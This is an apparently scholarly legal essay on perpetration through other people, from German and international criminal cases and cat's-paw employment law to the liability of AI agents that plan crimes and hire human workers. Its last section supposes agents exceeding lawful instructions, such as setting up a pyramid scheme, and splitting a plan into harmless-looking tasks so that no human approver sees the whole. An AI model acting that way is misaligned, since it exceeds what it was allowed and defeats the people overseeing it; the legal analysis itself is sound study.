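Nobody forced the policeman in the Cat King case of 1988 to act, and he knew he was trying to kill someone. Kretschmer (2020), in *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)*, calls it his favourite case in criminal law and says nobody could invent it.

The policeman lived with a woman, H, and a man, P. He was easily influenced and in love with H. She and P first persuaded him that pimps and gangsters were threatening her and that he had to protect her. Using acting tricks, mystical rituals and supposed powers of hypnosis and clairvoyance, they then convinced him that an evil being called the "Cat King" had threatened the world for thousands of years. They made him pass tests of courage and swear eternal loyalty to H. They were mostly amusing themselves at this stage.

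In mid-1986, H learned that a former boyfriend had married. She was jealous and decided to have the policeman kill the man's wife. P went along because he wanted to get rid of a rival. H told the policeman that the Cat King demanded the woman as a human sacrifice because of the policeman's many mistakes. She said the Cat King would destroy millions of people unless the policeman acted soon.

The policeman recognised that this would be murder. He looked for a way out and cited the commandment against killing. H and P answered that it did not apply to them because they had a divine mission to save humanity. In the end he weighed one life against millions and agreed. On 30 July 1986 he went to the woman's flower shop, pretended to want roses and stabbed her from behind with a knife that P had given him. When other people came to help her, he fled, expecting her to die, but she survived.

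The trial court gave H and P life sentences for attempted murder. It sentenced the policeman to nine years and ordered him placed in a psychiatric hospital.

The Federal Court agreed that the policeman was responsible for what he had done. German law does not allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, however many, so the attack would have been unlawful even if the Cat King had existed. The court classified his belief that he was allowed to do it as a mistake about the law that he could have avoided, which does not excuse him.

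The court also held that H and P had committed the attempted murder through him. It said that whether someone is a perpetrator by means depends on the kind and extent of the error and on how strongly the person behind influenced the person in front, rather than on rigid rules. H and P had deliberately created the policeman's error and used it to start and steer the attack, which in the court's view made him their instrument, even though he was culpable himself. German lawyers call someone in the position of H or P a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

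The policeman knew far more than the nurse with the syringe. Like the husband with the false diagnosis, he knew he was ending a life and was deceived about the reasons for it. The two cases seem to differ in how much the deceivers did. The doctor told one lie and waited, while H and P worked on the policeman over a long period, answered his objections whenever he looked for a reason to stop, set a deadline, and supplied the weapon and the method.

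### Can a responsible person be an instrument?

Many scholars think the court was wrong. They hold to the "principle of responsibility", under which a person who is criminally responsible for an act is never another's tool. The person behind them can only be an instigator or a helper.

Kretschmer supports the principle partly because it provides certainty. Judges can derive the answer from the policeman's own guilt, whereas the court's approach depends entirely on assessing the individual case. He also thinks it contradictory to call someone free and responsible when convicting him but unfree when convicting the people behind him. Finally, he argues that little is lost by calling those people instigators, because German law sets the same range of penalties for instigators and perpetrators.

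Defenders of the decision reply that responsibility and control are different things. Koch, for example, says that H and P in fact controlled the policeman and could direct him as they wished. Whether he could have seen through the story affects his guilt, but not how much power they had over him while he believed it. Other defenders add that several people can share responsibility for a crime, as joint perpetrators do.

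The choice of label also mattered more in this case than the argument about penalties suggests, because German courts treat murder and manslaughter as separate offences. The policeman had attacked an unsuspecting woman from behind, which can turn a killing into murder, but the court could not prove that H and P had intended him to attack that way. Kretschmer explains that if the court had treated them as instigators, they would have been guilty only of instigating manslaughter. They were guilty of attempted murder as perpetrators because of their own base motives. This difference gave the judges a practical reason to prefer the broader doctrine.

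The reply is convincing as an account of control. If the policeman had been a little less foolish, or a psychiatrist had found him slightly more ill, his guilt would have changed, but H and P would have had much the same power over him. A criminal court has good reason to prefer a fixed rule for the sake of certainty, but that does not justify inferring control from guilt.

A person can therefore be both blameworthy and an instrument. A manager who skips a required check of the building plans and approves the valve order may deserve discipline yet have had no control over what happened to the sprinklers.

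Since the Cat King case, scholars have argued about how far to take the idea. In one standard example, a man learns that an assassin is lying in wait for him and sends his enemy there instead. In the dusk, the assassin mistakes the enemy for the man and shoots him. In another, a man gets someone to destroy a third person's Kandinsky by calling it a worthless scrawl. The assassin is clearly guilty of killing and the vandal of damaging property, but most German scholars would also treat the man behind each of them as a perpetrator.

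Koch disagrees, saying that the assassin alone decided to kill a human being and that nobody can draw a workable line between errors that matter and errors that do not. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the act. The assassin controlled whether a man died, and the person who sent the victim controlled which man. A court has to choose one label for each of them, but someone assessing control does not.

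### Control through an organisation

Roxin developed his third form of control in response to how German courts had dealt with Nazi crimes. One defendant, an SS general, had been Himmler's liaison officer at Hitler's headquarters. He had organised the transport of Jews from the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka extermination camp, knowing that they would be killed. About 300,000 people died. In the 1960s the Federal Court treated him as a mere helper, because he had wanted to help Himmler carry out Himmler's task.

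Czisnik (2021), in *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963*, traces the idea that a commander acts through subordinates to a 1946 article by the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who did not work it out in detail. Roxin did so in 1963. A leading German law journal had rejected his article, and he later said that people still saw the subject as political.

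Koch lists three conditions for this form of control:

- The person behind has the power to give orders within a hierarchical organisation.
- The people who carry out the orders are replaceable.
- The organisation operates outside the law.

Roxin later added that belonging to the organisation must make the people who carry out the orders considerably more willing to commit such acts. He also accepted that the organisation has to break with the law only for the crimes in question, not in every respect.

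Control through such an organisation depends mainly on replaceability: if one person refuses to do the task, another will do it. Someone at the top therefore does not need to deceive or threaten any particular subordinate, or even know who will carry out the order. Roxin concluded that the real instrument is the organisation itself.

The Federal Court first relied on control through an organisation in 1994, in a case about killings at the border between East and West Germany. The defendants had belonged to the National Defence Council, the central body responsible for East Germany's defence and security. Orders based on its decisions required border guards to stop people from escaping, by killing them if necessary. The guards who fired were guilty as perpetrators. The trial court had convicted the Council members as instigators, and the prosecutors thought they were joint perpetrators with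 the guards. The Federal Court held that the Council members had killed through the guards.

In the court's view, a person behind can use an organisation's structures to set off regular procedures that lead "almost automatically" to the intended result, even though the person in front is fully responsible. It added that responsibility often increases with distance from the scene of the crime, which is a fair description of a state that shoots people who try to leave.

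Scholars disagree about whether the court made replaceability a requirement. Koch says it deliberately did not. Kretschmer thinks replaceability fits within the court's idea of organisational structures, and that the court differs from Roxin mainly because it does not require the organisation to operate outside the law.

The difference matters to anyone considering whether to refuse. Regular procedures can produce a reliable result simply because everyone usually complies. For the planner, this may be as good as having a hundred substitutes. But one refusal can still stop a plan that relies on habitual compliance, unless a substitute is ready.

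The court also said its approach could solve the problem of responsibility in business, and it has since applied it to ordinary companies. In one case, the managing director of an insolvent company let business continue, and an employee ordered goods worth 50,000 euros, knowing the company could not pay. Nobody could prove that the director had told him to, but the court convicted the director of fraud committed through the employee. Koch objects that the court used a general formula to get around a lack of evidence.

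Koch and Kretschmer think that the doctrine of control through an organisation should not apply to lawful companies, because employees can reasonably refuse to commit crimes and employment law protects those who refuse. Kretschmer notes that even German soldiers must disobey an order that would involve a crime. This is a good argument about what the law should expect of people, but it is weaker as a description of working life, where a manager who refuses to approve a ticket may find that a colleague has approved it instead.

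Someone who gives permission can also be the person behind the act. Koch describes an official who knowingly grants a business an unlawful permit to discharge waste water. The business relies on the permit and pollutes a river. Some courts and scholars treat the official as a perpetrator because he removed the decisive legal barrier, or gave the "green light". Koch thinks this metaphor is not enough to make him one, because he has no power over what the business does with its permit. Someone who approves an AI system's plan is often in much the same position once the work begins.

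### Doubts about replaceability

Ambos, in *Command responsibility and Organisationsherrschaft*, tests the idea of replaceability against particular events. If a border guard, or a whole patrol, had refused to shoot at someone climbing the wall, no other guards would have been there to take over, and the refugee would have escaped. The East German leaders could have replaced those guards the next day, but that would have been too late to prevent the escape.

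If Stashinsky had refused to kill, Moscow would have needed time to send someone else, perhaps too much time. Some tasks also need specialists, whom an organisation may be unable to replace quickly or at all. Ambos concludes that replacement usually comes after a refusal rather than at the same moment. The leaders can be sure that the organisation will continue its work, but not that this particular act will take place.

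He finds a further difficulty with officials in the middle, such as Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations. We have to treat Eichmann as replaceable to say that the top leaders controlled him, but as more than a replaceable part to say that he controlled the people below him.

Ambos keeps the theory but thinks it needs a basis in duty, which he takes from another German scholar, Uwe Murmann. A state has a duty to protect its citizens, so leaders who order one citizen to harm another abuse a special position of power. This abuse may justify calling the leaders perpetrators, but it is little help in deciding whether anyone in the chain could have stopped the act. That depends on the facts Ambos discusses in his criticism.

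His border example suggests asking how quickly a replacement would arrive. If the plumber refuses to close the valve at five in the afternoon and the company cannot send anyone else until morning, the building's sprinklers keep working overnight, and someone has those hours to find out why he refused. If the work-order system sends the job to another plumber within a minute, his refusal achieves very little unless the system passes on his reason with the job.

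### The International Criminal Court

Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers perpetration by means, in which someone commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". This wording rules out the principle of responsibility. It does not mention organisations, but the court's judges adopted much of Roxin's theory. Opinio Juris' *A New Approach to Criminal Responsibility* (2021) says they looked for organisations with enough subordinates that if one did not carry out an order, another would.

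Trial judges convicted Bosco Ntaganda, deputy chief of staff of an armed group in eastern Congo, of crimes that the group's fighters had committed in two operations. The judges relied partly on a theory called indirect co-perpetration, in which several leaders share a plan and carry it out through other people. The leaders must control those people to such a degree that the people's own will "becomes irrelevant". Each leader must also make an essential contribution to the crime and so have the power to frustrate it.

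On appeal, Ntaganda argued that he had little or no responsibility for crimes that fighters committed without his knowledge or far away from him. International Justice Monitor reported that the five judges rejected this argument in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeals of Mr Bosco Ntaganda and the Prosecutor* (2021). The presiding judge, Howard Morrison, voted to uphold the conviction but rejected the theory behind it.

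Morrison (2021) argued in *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison on Mr Ntaganda’s appeal* that the court did not face the problem Roxin's solution was meant to address, and so did not need it. The Rome Statute separately covers people who order crimes and people who contribute to the crimes of a group. It does not rank these forms of responsibility, and judges can account for each person's blame at sentencing.

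Morrison also thought that judges had found control where the evidence did not show it. Civilians from the Hema ethnic group had killed and looted in the town of Mongbwalu alongside Ntaganda's fighters. The trial judges held that the leaders controlled these civilians through the soldiers, because armed soldiers were present and the civilians followed orders. But the killing and looting continued after the armed group ordered them to stop. A witness described the civilians as "very badly organised and disorderly".

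This is strong evidence against control. People may follow an order to loot because they want to loot, so their obedience is weak evidence that whoever gave the order has power over them. Whether they obey an order to stop is a better test.

Ntaganda's superior commanded the second operation, while Ntaganda had helped to build up the force, discussed the plans and followed events by radio. Morrison was sure that Ntaganda was criminally responsible, but doubted that he could have prevented the crimes.

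Morrison's most far-reaching objection is that commanders are usually as replaceable as the people who carry out their orders. If a commander had a crisis of conscience and withdrew, the organisation would "roll on" without him, so it is hard to see how he had the power to frustrate the crime. Roxin's answer is that people remain responsible even if someone else would have taken their place. Morrison accepted this as a statement about guilt, but said that it makes talk of essential contributions and control unnecessary. If Morrison is right, an organisation can commit crimes reliably without any one person being able to stop it.

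Other judges disagreed with him. According to ICJ Kenya's *Ntaganda case*, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza wrote that Article 25(3)(a) does include indirect co-perpetration. After the decision, Just Security's *The ICC Ntaganda Appeals Judgment* was "still puzzled" about whether the theory was valid.

The court continued to use it. In December 2022, the court unanimously confirmed the convictions of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. According to the International Criminal Court's *Sentencia Corte Penal Internacional Fiscal v. Dominic Ongwen* (2022), the trial judges had found him responsible as an indirect perpetrator and indirect co-perpetrator of crimes during the group's attacks.

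The rebels had abducted Ongwen as a child, and he grew up under the control of the organisation through which he later controlled others. He argued that he had acted under duress. The appeal judges accepted that he had suffered greatly, but found that he faced no threat of imminent death or serious injury at the time of his crimes.

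## When an approver's own decision breaks the link to the planner

An innocent agent usually performs a task, such as giving an injection or delivering a box, whereas an approver's task is to decide, which has little point unless they can say no. Courts have often had to determine whether such a decision breaks the link between a harm and the person who prompted the decision. Roughly, it does if the decider reaches it independently, using their own information and judgment. But people can use their judgment conscientiously and still do what someone else planned.

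### Police officers at a staged scene

Joseph Bailey and Gordon Murdock lived about two miles apart near Roanoke, Virginia, and had repeatedly threatened each other over citizens' band radio. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Bailey v. Commonwealth* (1985) describes their last conversation, one evening in May 1983, when both were drunk. Bailey knew that Murdock could hardly see, owned a handgun and lost his temper when anyone insulted his hero, General Patton. Bailey insulted Patton, told Murdock to wait on his porch with the gun, and said he was coming to hurt or kill him. Then he called the police anonymously to report a man on a porch waving a gun.

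The officers who went to look saw nothing. Bailey got back on the radio, taunted Murdock for staying indoors and said he would arrive in a blue and white car, the same colors as the local police cars. In a second call to the police, Bailey claimed to be right next to Murdock and said Murdock was threatening to shoot anything that moved. He did not mention that Murdock was drunk, nearly blind and agitated.

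This time three officers went. After several minutes Murdock came out and sat on the top step with something shiny beside him. One officer twice told him to leave the gun and walk away. Murdock picked it up and fired at him, and all three officers shot back. As he lay wounded, Murdock said several times that he hadn't known they were the police.

A jury convicted Bailey of involuntary manslaughter, and he received six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. On appeal he argued that he had been at home and had not controlled anyone. He accepted that the officers had acted in self-defence. The Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the conviction because Bailey had set out to harm Murdock and had used the officers to do it, which made them his "innocent or unwitting agents". The officers did not have to share his goal, and their decision to shoot did not break the chain of causation, since the jury could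 find that Bailey should have foreseen it.

The officers used their own judgment. On the first visit, they checked the porch against Bailey's story, found nobody there and took no action. Bailey then changed what they would find, and when they checked again on the second visit, they saw a man with a gun. Checking a claim in person is of little use if whoever made the claim can arrange the scene.

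The decision is less convincing about the death itself. The jury only had to find gross recklessness, which falls short of the intention that Williams required. The judges said the evening might have ended in Murdock's arrest or injury instead. Bailey controlled the confrontation, but he had much less control over whether anyone died.

### Deceived judges

German scholars disagree about whether a judge can be someone's tool. In an example from Koch, a man gives false evidence against his enemy. The court believes him and sends the enemy to prison. Under the prevailing view, the liar commits unlawful imprisonment through the judges by exploiting their ignorance, as in other cases of control through error. The judges act lawfully because the evidence before them justifies the verdict.

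Koch objects that a German criminal court has a duty to investigate the true facts and is free in how it weighs the evidence. Someone who lies to the court influences its decision without controlling it, and German law already punishes false testimony and false accusations. A police officer making a provisional arrest, by contrast, has no duty to investigate everything and has to judge only whether the conditions for an arrest, such as strong suspicion, are met. Koch therefore accepts that someone who deceives an officer about those conditions may commit unlawful imprisonment through the officer.

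This is a sensible distinction, but a duty to find the truth helps only if there is some way to find it. A court that can question other witnesses is much better placed than an officer on a doorstep. But if the liar and his enemy were alone at the time of the supposed crime, the court may be able to check little more than the officer could.

English judges faced a real case of this kind in *Fitzjohn v Mackinder* (1861), which Lord Keith recounts in the House of Lords case *Martin v. Watson* (1995). A man sued another for a debt and produced a ledger with a forged signature. The defendant denied that the signature was his, but the judge disbelieved him and ordered the claimant to prosecute him for perjury. The defendant was acquitted, then sued the claimant and won.

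The judge in that case had heard both sides and could have decided either way. Lord Keith thought that the judge, realistically, had started the prosecution, but that the creditor could not escape liability for an order his own false evidence had produced. So a person can make a genuine decision while someone else remains responsible for it.

### Complaints that nobody else can check

The man in *Fitzjohn* sued for malicious prosecution, a civil claim against someone who has brought a groundless criminal case out of malice. The claimant must first show that the defendant was the prosecutor. When the police brought the charge, judges must decide whether the person who complained to the police counts as the prosecutor.

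In *Martin v. Watson*, Mr Martin and Mrs Watson were neighbours who had been on bad terms for years. In July 1989, Watson told the police that Martin had exposed himself to her over the garden fence. A detective took her statement and obtained a warrant. The police arrested Martin, but prosecutors offered no evidence in court. Martin sued Watson. A county court judge found her accusations untrue and awarded him £3,500. Watson argued that she had not prosecuted anyone, because a police officer had signed the charge.

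The House of Lords held that she had. Only she could know the facts of the alleged offence, so it was "virtually impossible for the police officer to exercise any independent discretion or judgment". Lord Keith relied on cases from other Commonwealth countries, including one in which a New Zealand judge had listed ways an informant becomes the real prosecutor. The informant may give the police information that practically compels them to bring a charge, tell them a lie without which they would not have gone ahead, or withhold something that would have stopped them. A ticket that leaves out the sprinklers has the same effect as withholding information, whether or not anyone meant to hide them.

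"Virtually impossible" is probably too strong. In August, Watson made another accusation of the same kind to a different constable, who thought it preposterous and took no action. This constable had no obvious way of checking it either, but he could judge whether it was plausible. His scepticism did not help Martin, because the warrant already existed and the police arrested Martin two days later.

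The Court of Appeal's *Hunt v AB* (2009) shows the limits of the rule. A man convicted of rape sued the complainant after an appeal court quashed his conviction. She had not gone to the police. Someone she had confided in told them years later, and a detective pressed her hard to give evidence. A prosecutor then reviewed statements from several people and decided to prosecute. The judges held that the police and prosecutors, not the complainant, had brought the case. There was no finding that she had been untruthful.

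Sedley LJ added that even someone who goes straight to the police is not normally the prosecutor. For her to count as one, the claimant would have to prove that she deliberately manipulated the authorities into doing something they would not otherwise have done.

Moore-Bick LJ thought such cases would be rare but possible, and gave *Moon v Kent County Council* (1996) as an example. A council employee analysed a bus company's records, and his evidence led to its managing director being prosecuted for understating revenue to obtain subsidies. At the trial, the employee accepted that the council might actually owe the company money. The council later argued that the police and prosecutors had been an independent filter between its employee and the prosecution. The judges allowed the managing director's claim to proceed because the analysis was very complex and the employee had not told the police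 its full implications, so the police arguably could not judge it.

In *The Ministry of Justice (Sued As the Home Office) v Scott* (2009), a month after *Hunt*, the Court of Appeal had to look more closely at what makes a decision independent. A prisoner sued the ministry after a court acquitted him of assaulting an officer. Five prison officers had given consistent statements against him, and no camera had captured the events. When the police passed on his own complaint of assault, they added an exclamation mark. The prosecutor advised bringing charges before she had seen any medical evidence. Because the ministry wanted the claim dismissed without a trial, the judges had to assume his account was true. They let the claim continue.

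Longmore LJ did not criticise the prosecutor, and accepted that she had made up her own mind on the information she had. But he said that an independent judgment must be "exercised independently of the mere assertion of the potential witnesses". This is the most useful definition in these cases because a prosecutor, or a manager, can decide sincerely without having an independent basis for the decision. Five statements are not much better than one if the witnesses are acting together.

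### The cat's paw

American employment lawyers call a manager who unknowingly carries out a colleague's biased plan a "cat's paw". The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws and the monkey takes the chestnuts.

In the US Supreme Court case *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the manager was Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources. The justices described the facts in the way most favourable to Vincent Staub, a technician and army reservist, because a jury had found for him. Staub's supervisor resented his military duties and wanted to get rid of him. She gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. Her boss later told Buck that Staub had violated the terms of the warning. Buck reviewed Staub's personnel file and fired him. When Staub then complained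 that the supervisor had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck discussed this with another personnel officer but did not ask the supervisor about it.

The jury awarded Staub $57,640. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied blindly on the supervisors. She had also read Staub's file and spoken to a co-worker who had complained about him. But the file included an earlier warning from one of the supervisors, so by reading it Buck was partly checking the supervisors' accusation against another of their own.

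The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. Justice Scalia wrote that an earlier biased act can still be a cause of the harm when a later decision-maker uses judgment, because an injury can have several causes. He also declined to hold that an investigation automatically removes the effect of bias. The hospital would have escaped liability if its investigation had led to Staub's dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. But the biased report may remain a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. An investigator who relies on the biased supervisor's facts has in effect left the fact-finding to the supervisor.

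Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but not with this rule. He thought an employer hands over the decision if its manager merely rubber-stamps a supervisor's recommendation, or ignores a warning that the information may be biased. But he thought a reasonable investigation should protect the employer. He wrote that a judge who believes a witness does not give the witness part of the judge's power, and that the same is true of a manager who believes a supervisor.

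Scalia replied that a supervisor acts for the employer, while a witness does not act for anyone the claimant is suing. That is a good answer to whether the hospital should pay, but it does not show how much control Buck had. Alito's comparison is more helpful there. A judge can test a witness's account through cross-examination and by hearing the other side. Buck had heard Staub's side and could have questioned the supervisor, perhaps in one conversation.

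### Boards that sign other people's plans

Some approvers receive a complete plan with the documents ready to sign. British tax judges have often dealt with such approvers, because a foreign company is resident in the United Kingdom if its central management and control is actually there. If people in Britain draw up the plans and directors abroad sign them, the judges have to decide who manages the company.

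*Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), a Court of Appeal case that lawyers usually call *Wood v Holden*, arose from a couple's sale of their chain of greetings card shops. The accountants Price Waterhouse designed a scheme to reduce the tax using a Dutch company, Eulalia, whose only managing director was a trust company from the ABN AMRO banking group. Five days after the trust company's appointment, its representatives had authority to sign papers that Price Waterhouse had drafted. Under these papers, Eulalia bought almost half the shares in the card business's holding company with £23.7 million borrowed from the seller. It sold them three months later for about £30.8 million.

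The special commissioners, who first heard the tax appeal, found no evidence that the trust company had considered how anyone had arrived at the £23.7 million. They said that management requires more than signing documents, and that an effective decision requires "some minimum level of information". They accepted that there were strong commercial reasons for the later sale, and remarked that the decision "made itself" to a considerable extent.

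A High Court judge, Park J, reversed their ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. The appeal judges distinguished outsiders who propose, advise and influence from those who dictate decisions or bypass the board. Park J accepted that directors who sign documents "mindlessly" may not be managing a company. But if they consider whether to sign, the decision is theirs, even if they should have looked into the matter more deeply.

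Park J also noted that the trust company had engaged Price Waterhouse to advise Eulalia on the later sale and had received two written reports. This is rather weak evidence of independence, since the advice came from the firm that had designed the scheme. Rebecca Murray argues in *Degree of Influence* that the case was wrongly decided.

The First-tier Tribunal reached a different outcome in *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009). Dieter Bock owned Laerstate, a Dutch company that had bought a large stake in Lonrho, a company he helped run from London. Laerstate's other director, Johannes Trapman, who was unpaid, signed some of its most important documents, including a 1996 agreement on options to sell its Lonrho shares, of which it held more than 143 million.

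Ross Martin's *Ex director control shifts corporate residency* reports that the judges found Bock had controlled Laerstate from the UK, even after he resigned as a director in August 1996. They rejected the company's argument that its resolutions and signatures abroad were the acts of control. Trapman had signed documents when told to and handled routine matters such as the accounts. Under the legal test, as described in Taxation's *Resident in the UK* (2009), control is a question of fact and is not necessarily located where the directors meet.

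Trapman had considerable formal power. While there were two directors, a tied vote defeated any resolution, and Bock could no longer sign for the company after he resigned. But the articles allowed the shareholders to dismiss a director at any time, and Bock held all the shares, so he could have replaced Trapman if Trapman had refused to sign.

### What makes a decision independent

The judges in these cases used different words, but they looked for an approver with a source of facts that the planner does not control, a duty to inquire and the means to do so, and the power to refuse. The approver must also actually use their judgment.

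| Approver | Independent facts | Duty and means to inquire | Power to refuse | Used judgment | Broke the link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers at Murdock's house | No, Bailey had staged the scene | Limited | Little once Murdock fired | Yes | No |
| Detective in Martin's case | None found | Duty, but few means | Yes | Unclear, as he did not testify | No |
| Prosecutor in *Hunt* | Some, from other witnesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
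| Prosecutor in *Scott* | Very little | Yes, but medical evidence was missing | Yes | Yes | Arguably not |
| Buck | Some, but the file included the warning | Yes, but she did not ask the supervisor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eulalia's trust company | Little beyond the planner's advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to the judges | Yes |
| Trapman | Unclear | Yes, as a director | On paper | Little, according to the judges | No |

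Most of these approvers had the power to refuse, and most used some judgment, so neither is enough to break the link. Where the approver got the facts seems to matter more, although *Wood v Holden* does not fit that pattern. The appeal judges there treated a poorly informed decision as a real one, whereas Longmore LJ wanted a judgment based on more than what the witnesses said.

Part of the explanation is that the tax judges only had to say where a company's decisions were made, and even an uninformed decision is made somewhere. But for someone who relies on an approver to catch mistakes, the special commissioners' demand for a minimum level of information is the better test, even though their decision was overturned on appeal.

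The judges also disagreed about what a predictable approval shows. In *Scott*, Pill LJ described the prosecutor's decision as "entirely predictable" and treated this as a sign that the prison officers might have procured it. Park J saw no problem with everyone confidently expecting Eulalia's board to agree. Predictability is weak evidence in either direction, because a careful board will approve a good plan as reliably as a careless board will. It would be more useful to know whether Eulalia's board would have rejected a bad plan.

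The cases also disagree on whether an approver's decision has to replace the planner's influence. In *Hunt*, the complainant was not the prosecutor because the police and prosecutors made an independent decision. In *Staub*, Buck's decision and the supervisors' bias could both be causes of the dismissal. *Staub* is closer to how control usually works, since a manager may have real power over whether a plan goes ahead while the planner largely determines what the manager knows about it.

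Courts give great weight to whether the person who supplied the information was lying. In *Danby v Beardsley* (1880), a man wrongly told a constable that someone had stolen his horse clippers, which led to the arrest and prosecution of their real owner. The judges held that the man was not the prosecutor, and Lord Keith later stressed that the man had honestly believed the clippers were his. But Moore-Bick LJ observed in *Hunt* that prosecutors who have only one person's word face the same difficulty whether or not that person is telling the truth. The manager with the valve ticket would likewise be in the same position whether someone had deliberately left out the sprinklers or nobody had thought of them.

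## When the planner is an AI system and people carry out its tasks

Who left the sprinklers off the ticket matters a great deal to a court, but not to the manager. Mrs Watson and Bailey had both deceived the police, so judges had someone to hold liable. If an AI agent wrote the ticket and nobody told it to leave out the sprinklers, the manager and the plumber may both look like instruments, with no person using them.

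### Splitting a plan into harmless tasks

Krook examines the most serious version of this problem, in which an AI agent plans a crime and hires people through gig-work websites for the parts that need a human body. The agent breaks its goal into sub-tasks and gives them to different people, whom Krook calls "taskers". He compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. In his main example, the agent divides the preparations for a terrorist attack into a handful of legal errands. Someone who runs one errand has no way of recognising the attack, and English law would treat that person as an innocent agent.

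Splitting a plan can have this effect without any lies. Suppose two separate water supplies feed the sprinklers, and the maintenance agent sends a different plumber to shut the valve on each. At nine o'clock, each plumber works out that the valve feeds the sprinklers, checks that the other supply is on, and concludes that it is safe to go ahead. By ten past nine, both valves are shut and the sprinklers have no water. Each plumber understood their own job, but neither knew about the other work order, and they could not have discovered it by examining the pipes.

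Managers also routinely divide large jobs among people who know only their own part. An AI agent that does the same isn't necessarily hiding anything, so splitting a job isn't in itself a warning sign.

### Who would be liable

Krook announces three scenarios: an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal, a user whose identity and intentions nobody can establish, and a team of agents that together hire people. He later adds two more, a user who deliberately asks for a crime and a group of users with no clear leader. For each, he asks whether existing law, mainly English law, would hold the user, the developer, the hired worker or the agent itself liable. The agent is never liable, so the table leaves it out.

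| Scenario in Krook | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User deliberately asks for a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Unknown user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
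| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Counting the agent, this makes 20 outcomes. Krook finds that liability is clear in one, depends on someone's knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and is absent in nine. He concludes that the law has a serious responsibility gap.

The count overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the agent itself, once in each scenario, and the law's inability to convict a tool used in a crime is not considered a gap. A sixth concerns the unknown user, who may well be guilty but whom the police cannot find. The gap is clearest in the scenario where an agent goes beyond a lawful instruction. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, with hired people running the company and its meetings. The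 user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired people may not have understood what they were part of.

In one respect the gap is wider than Krook thinks. He says a user who asks for one crime is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. He relies on a 1985 case, *Chan Wing-siu*, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that case's rule in *Jogee*. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that someone intended to assist or encourage the larger crime. A user who suspects the agent might do something worse and lets it carry on may therefore escape liability for the worse crime.

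Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safety limits. Where a risk is common knowledge, he would hold both users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of a mental element. He compares the users' liability to the UK's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. Developers would be strictly liable for large-scale harm to society, and courts could infer a company's state of mind from how it tests and protects its products.

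Strict liability for hired workers is the weakest of these proposals. Krook proposes it in his introduction and conclusion, but his section on the workers argues only that they must know the essential facts of the crime. He adds there that courts may come to expect reasonable care from people who deal with AI agents. Reasonable care is the better standard. In Krook's example, it would require someone to stop and ask questions if an agent told them to accept a huge transfer of money. Strict liability could punish the two plumbers, who checked everything they could. It might usefully lead people to refuse jobs that nobody will explain, but a person who earns a few euros for an errand can hardly investigate the client.

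### Instruments with nobody behind them

Innocent agency and perpetration by means both require a guilty person behind the act. The law does not recognize an AI agent as a person or attribute intent to it, so a court has no mental element to combine with the plumber's conduct.

This is no obstacle if a person wanted the crime. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) separates crimes that people commit with AI from crimes that an AI system in effect commits by itself. A robbery that a user tells an agent to organise belongs in the first group. The agent and the people it hires are links between the user and the robbery, much like the two daughters who passed on the poisoned powder in 1665.

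According to Coco, most scholars treat AI as a tool and look for the human who used it. Coco cites the international lawyer Paola Gaeta for the view that even the most advanced autonomous weapons are only means of warfare. The criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy suggested something similar for ordinary crimes in a 2010 article. In one of his three models, the AI system is the innocent agent, and the user or programmer who exploits it is the perpetrator.

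The pyramid scheme is a harder case for this approach. Treating the agent as a tool may allow a court to attribute its conduct to the user, but the user still lacked the required intention. Hallevy's second model addresses this by making liability depend on whether the crime was a natural and probable consequence that the user or programmer should have foreseen. That amounts to a test of carelessness, and carelessness is not enough for most serious offences, including fraud.

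Some scholars Coco discusses would convict people who knew that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". One example is someone who uses a system trained for one environment in another where it predictably fails. This standard could cover a user who had seen the agent set up one pyramid scheme and gave it the same instruction again, but it would not cover a first-time user.

Marta Bo, who has written on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, focuses on programmers because they can control how a system behaves before anyone uses it. This control is real, since the developers of the money-making agent could have required it to get the user's consent before registering a company. But controlling a general kind of behaviour does not give a developer control over what happens in a particular case, and the developer may know nothing about this user or these hired workers. Coco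 also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers, engineers, companies and operators contribute to an AI system that it is hard to identify one person responsible for what it did.

Under the law of war, commanders have a duty to supervise their subordinates and can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known about. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that courts treat software systems that recommend military targets as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders. They would have to test the system, monitor it, override it when necessary and look for reasonably available information before accepting its recommendations.

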